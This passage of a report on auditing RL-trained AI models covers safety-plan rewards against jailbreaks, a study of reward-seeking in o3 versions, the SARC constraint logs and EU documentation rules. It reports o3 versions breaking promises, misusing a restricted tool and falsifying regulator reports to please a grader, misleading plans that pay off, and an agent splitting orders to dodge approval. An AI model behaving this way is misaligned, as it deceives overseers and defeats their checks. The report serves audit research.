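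In training, simple programs compare the plan's label and action with the correct ones for each prompt. The main part of the reward depends on both the plan and the answer:

| Plan | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |
| Malformed | 0 | 0 |

The full reward is a weighted sum of scores for safety, leaks, the plan, helpfulness and format. The table is meant to stop the model from refusing everything. The model earns 2 points for refusing a harmful request if it identified the threat in its plan, and loses half a point if it did not.

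Jampani and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways and tested it on 300 jailbreak prompts, 300 attempts to extract instructions and 300 benign requests:

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Extraction attempts that succeed | Benign requests refused | Correct threat label | Answer matches plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 26.7% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 56.0% | 62.0% |
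| Reward for the answer alone | 20.5% | 0.9% | 15.6% | no plan | no plan |
| Free-form reasoning before the answer | 18.9% | 0.9% | 9.8% | no label | 68.1% |
| Weighted sum of plan and answer scores | 24.0% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 58.0% | 65.2% |
| Answer reward tied to a correct plan | 11.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 72.2% | 80.1% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they differ only in how the component scores were combined, with the same model, data and scores. With a weighted sum, the model did little better than before reinforcement learning. Tying the answer's reward to the plan roughly halved successful jailbreaks and cut unnecessary refusals by more than 80 per cent. Earlier experiments on mathematics showed a similar advantage when a model was rewarded for brevity only if its answer was correct.

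The log is still unreliable. Even with the best method, 28 per cent of threat labels were wrong, 17 per cent of plans were malformed and a fifth of answers did not match their plans. Jampani and colleagues repeated only this method, using three random seeds. They used small models and tested only single messages, not attacks spread over a conversation.

The reward table has a weakness that matters for auditing. An unsafe answer loses 2 points if the plan has correctly identified the threat, but loses nothing if the plan calls the request benign. A model that is likely to give an unsafe answer can therefore do better by mislabelling the request. If it answers safely with probability $u$ whatever the plan says, the correct plan earns more on average only when

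$$2u - 2(1-u) > -0.5u$$

This means $u$ must be above about 0.44. The trained model resists most jailbreaks, so a correct plan usually earns more reward. But on the requests where the model is most likely to fail, this part of the reward is higher for a misleading log. The separate score for a correct plan reduces the incentive to mislead, but it would have to be at least 2 points to remove that incentive for a model that is certain to answer unsafely.

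### When tying the signals together helps an auditor

Tying the answer to the report works best when someone other than the model can check the report. Jampani and colleagues had a label for every training prompt, so training could reward a correct plan without trusting the model. A confession about a hidden trick usually has no such label, and penalizing the trick whenever the model admits it would again give the model a reason to hide it.

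The model commits to a plan before it answers, so software can enforce the plan. If the plan is to refuse but the answer partly complies, the system can replace the answer with a standard refusal and record the mismatch. A confession comes after the answer, so it can include problems that nobody foresaw when the model started.

A plan also shows an auditor where a failure began. The model may have misjudged the request, chosen the wrong action or ignored its own plan, and each fault needs a different fix. Jampani and colleagues give the example of a new version that resists slightly more attacks but labels many more benign requests as jailbreaks. An auditor who read the plans would see that the model had become too cautious, even though measuring attack success alone would suggest progress.

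They do not claim that the plan reveals what drives the answer. Training rewards the model for making its plan and answer agree, and the model could achieve that by choosing the answer first and writing a plan to fit. An auditor could test whether the plan controls the answer by editing the plan and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Models that side with their grader

Once a developer trains a model on a signal, a good reading can mean either that the model behaves well or that it has learned to produce good readings. This applies to cost models, plans and confessions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that training against misbehaviour may only teach a model what is rewarded, without changing its underlying preferences.

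*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Ordinary tests don't easily show this, because a model that follows its developer behaves like one that follows its grader whenever the two agree. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows whether the model follows the grader or the leadership.

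They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish the task without it. These are the shares of cases in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
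|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about as often after being told that the grader rewards finishing the task as it had before reading any of the documents. When told that the grader rewards honesty, it kept the promise most of the time. It was honest when it thought honesty would score well, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

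In a second test, closer to auditing, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Again, the late version's honesty depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early version's did. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also grew during training, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

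To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please one of the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which one each model favoured. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

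Reading the models' reasoning would have missed some cases in which they acted to please the grader. In tests aimed at this behaviour, the two o3 versions did so in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts but mentioned the grader in only 30 to 32 per cent. Telling a model what its grader prefers is also an unreliable way to test for the behaviour, because models sometimes recognize the test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognized it and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

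These findings come from versions of o3 without safety training, so they do not show how often released models behave this way. They do suggest a limit on what confessions can prove. A model that tries to satisfy its grader will confess as long as it believes the confession grader rewards honesty, as OpenAI's training teaches it to believe. It might stop if it came to believe that nobody was grading, or that admitting a fault would lead developers to change it. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the confession grader rewards and comparing their confessions.

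An auditor should therefore ask which signals the developer used in training and keep some unused ones for the audit. OpenAI's statement that it put no significant direct pressure on GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is useful because it helps auditors judge whether the chain of thought can be one of those signals.

### Records that the model does not write

Software outside the model can also keep the record. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes this for agents that act through tools, such as a program that places a company's orders. The name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints, and the framework treats constraints as a separate part of the design. Each constraint has a written entry with five fields:

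- **Source:** the law, contract or company policy behind the constraint.
- **Class:** hard if the system must never break it, soft if a violation has a stated cost, or escalation if a person must decide.
- **Test:** a condition that software can check.
- **Place:** whether the check happens before, during or after the action.
- **Response:** what the system does when the test detects a problem.

For example, the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. A company with a purchasing agent might turn this into a rule that software holds every order of €50,000 or more until a manager decides, and denies the order if nobody responds within 600 seconds. An auditor can trace the rule from the law to the log entry for each order.

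The framework also requires the designer to declare the reward, either as a sum of named parts with explicit weights or as a strict order of priorities. An auditor would then have the reward formula and the constraints in the same document.

Besanson argues that a penalty in the reward cannot replace a hard constraint. A fixed penalty stops deterring a risky action once the chance of a violation is low enough, as in the example of the delivery car with better brakes. The argument is strongest for rare violations whose probability nobody knows, because a designer who knew that the risk never fell below some level could choose a large enough penalty.

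To test the framework, Besanson simulated a purchasing agent that earned reward for spending as much as possible. It handled 1,000 orders in each of 50 runs. Large orders needed approval, first-time suppliers needed review, and spending was supposed to slow down once the total for the past 24 hours reached €475,000. These are averages per run:

| Method | Large orders without approval | Times over the spending threshold | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to a person |
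|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks after the fact | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Filter on the agent's text | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Fixed rule for large orders | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| General rule engine | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

The experiment provides little evidence about whether SARC is better than the other methods. Two simpler methods also stopped every unapproved large order. SARC's main advantage, an 89.5 per cent reduction in overspending compared with the rule engine, came from slowing spending, a response Besanson had not given the other methods. Besanson acknowledges this and expects that a rule engine with the same response would do about as well. The experiment does show how much can go wrong when a designer leaves out a response, and how much time human review takes: 16 hours for 160 cases, at six minutes each.

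The zeros also depend on perfect checks. When Besanson made the test miss 10 per cent of violations and the enforcement fail 5 per cent of the time, 3.66 unapproved large orders got through per run. That is still far fewer than the 26.8 when checks came only after the fact.

SARC's main benefit for auditors is a program that compares the log with the written constraints. For every recorded action, it checks that the system applied each relevant constraint at a suitable point and gave the declared response, and that the log shows who had authority for the action. The program needs no access to the model or its prompts. It found no discrepancies in any of the 50 runs.

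However, a result can be clean even when a violation has occurred. If the test for a constraint misses a violation, the log records that the test ran and found nothing, so the program detects no discrepancy. An action that bypasses the logging system does not appear in the log.

Besanson also warns that a system can be "auditable against the wrong specification". Suppose the agent splits an €80,000 order into two orders of €40,000. Neither reaches the €50,000 threshold, so the log shows full compliance even though no manager saw the purchase. A rule can also become outdated when courts or regulators reinterpret the law behind it. Besanson therefore recommends that every rule have an owner, an approval record and a history of changes. Auditors have to check that the rules are right as well as that the system followed them.

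### Documents that explain the reward

A log of constraints shows what the system did, but not why its designers chose a particular reward. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records those reasons. A Reward Report states what a system optimizes for, what its designers expect to happen and what assumptions they made. The designers update it as the system changes. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier proposal, argues that designers need such documents because the field lacks ways to audit reinforcement learning systems before and after release.

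The closest existing document is a model card, which describes a finished model and its performance. Gilbert and colleagues argue that publishing a new card for each version is not enough, because model cards do not explain why designers chose a learning method or what evidence would show their assumptions were wrong. They also want designers to record how a system changes the conditions around it after release, as when a navigation program creates a traffic jam by sending many drivers down the same shortcut.

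A Reward Report has six sections. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), the section on optimization intent covers performance measures and ways the system might fail. Another section covers the outside organizations the system deals with and how it stays accountable to them. Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and others for a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control.

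A Reward Report might have helped with the GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI would have had to record that it was adding user ratings to the reward, what it expected them to improve and what would count as a failure. A reviewer might then have asked how OpenAI planned to measure flattery. But the report depends on its writers' honesty and foresight, and an auditor would still need the training log to check whether a safety cost stayed within its limit.

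### What EU law requires developers to document

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, which include some systems used in hiring, education and policing. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. Four of the requirements come close to asking for the reward and its safety costs:

| Required in the documentation | What an auditor could still lack |
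|---|---|
| The system's optimization goal and how much its various parameters matter | the separate reward terms and their weights |
| Decisions about trade-offs in the technical solutions used to comply with the Act | trade-offs between task reward and safety made for other reasons |
| Measures of accuracy, robustness and compliance, with signed and dated test reports and test logs | the record of costs during training |
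| Relevant changes to the system over its lifetime | the effect of each change on the reward |

The annex does not mention reward components, limits on safety costs or training logs. The first requirement could cover them on a broad reading, since a penalty weight is a parameter that affects what the system optimizes for. On a narrow reading, the delivery company could meet the requirement by writing that its car is designed to complete deliveries quickly while avoiding collisions, and that both goals are important. The company could write the same sentence whether the penalty prevented every collision or was too low to deter dangerous driving.

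The requirement for test logs is more useful. If a company tests for collisions separately, an authority can check the results without knowing how training combined collision costs with the task reward. But the company chooses what to measure, so the annex does not guarantee a separate figure for every kind of harm.

The Act has a similar rule for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Annex XI, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires documentation of the key design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is designed to optimize for, "as applicable". Companies that build products on these models receive less information. The part of Annex XII on how the model was developed, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers the tools needed to use the model, its input and output formats and its training data, but not what the model was trained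 to optimize.

The documentation for high-risk systems is also not written for the public. Article 11, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 11 Technical Documentation*, requires it to give national authorities and notified bodies (organizations that assess whether products comply) the information they need to judge compliance. Independent researchers and customers would have to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

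Most of these duties will not apply to stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, because a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, a developer that keeps a separate cost log for such a system can decide whether to show it to an auditor, unless a contract or another law requires disclosure.
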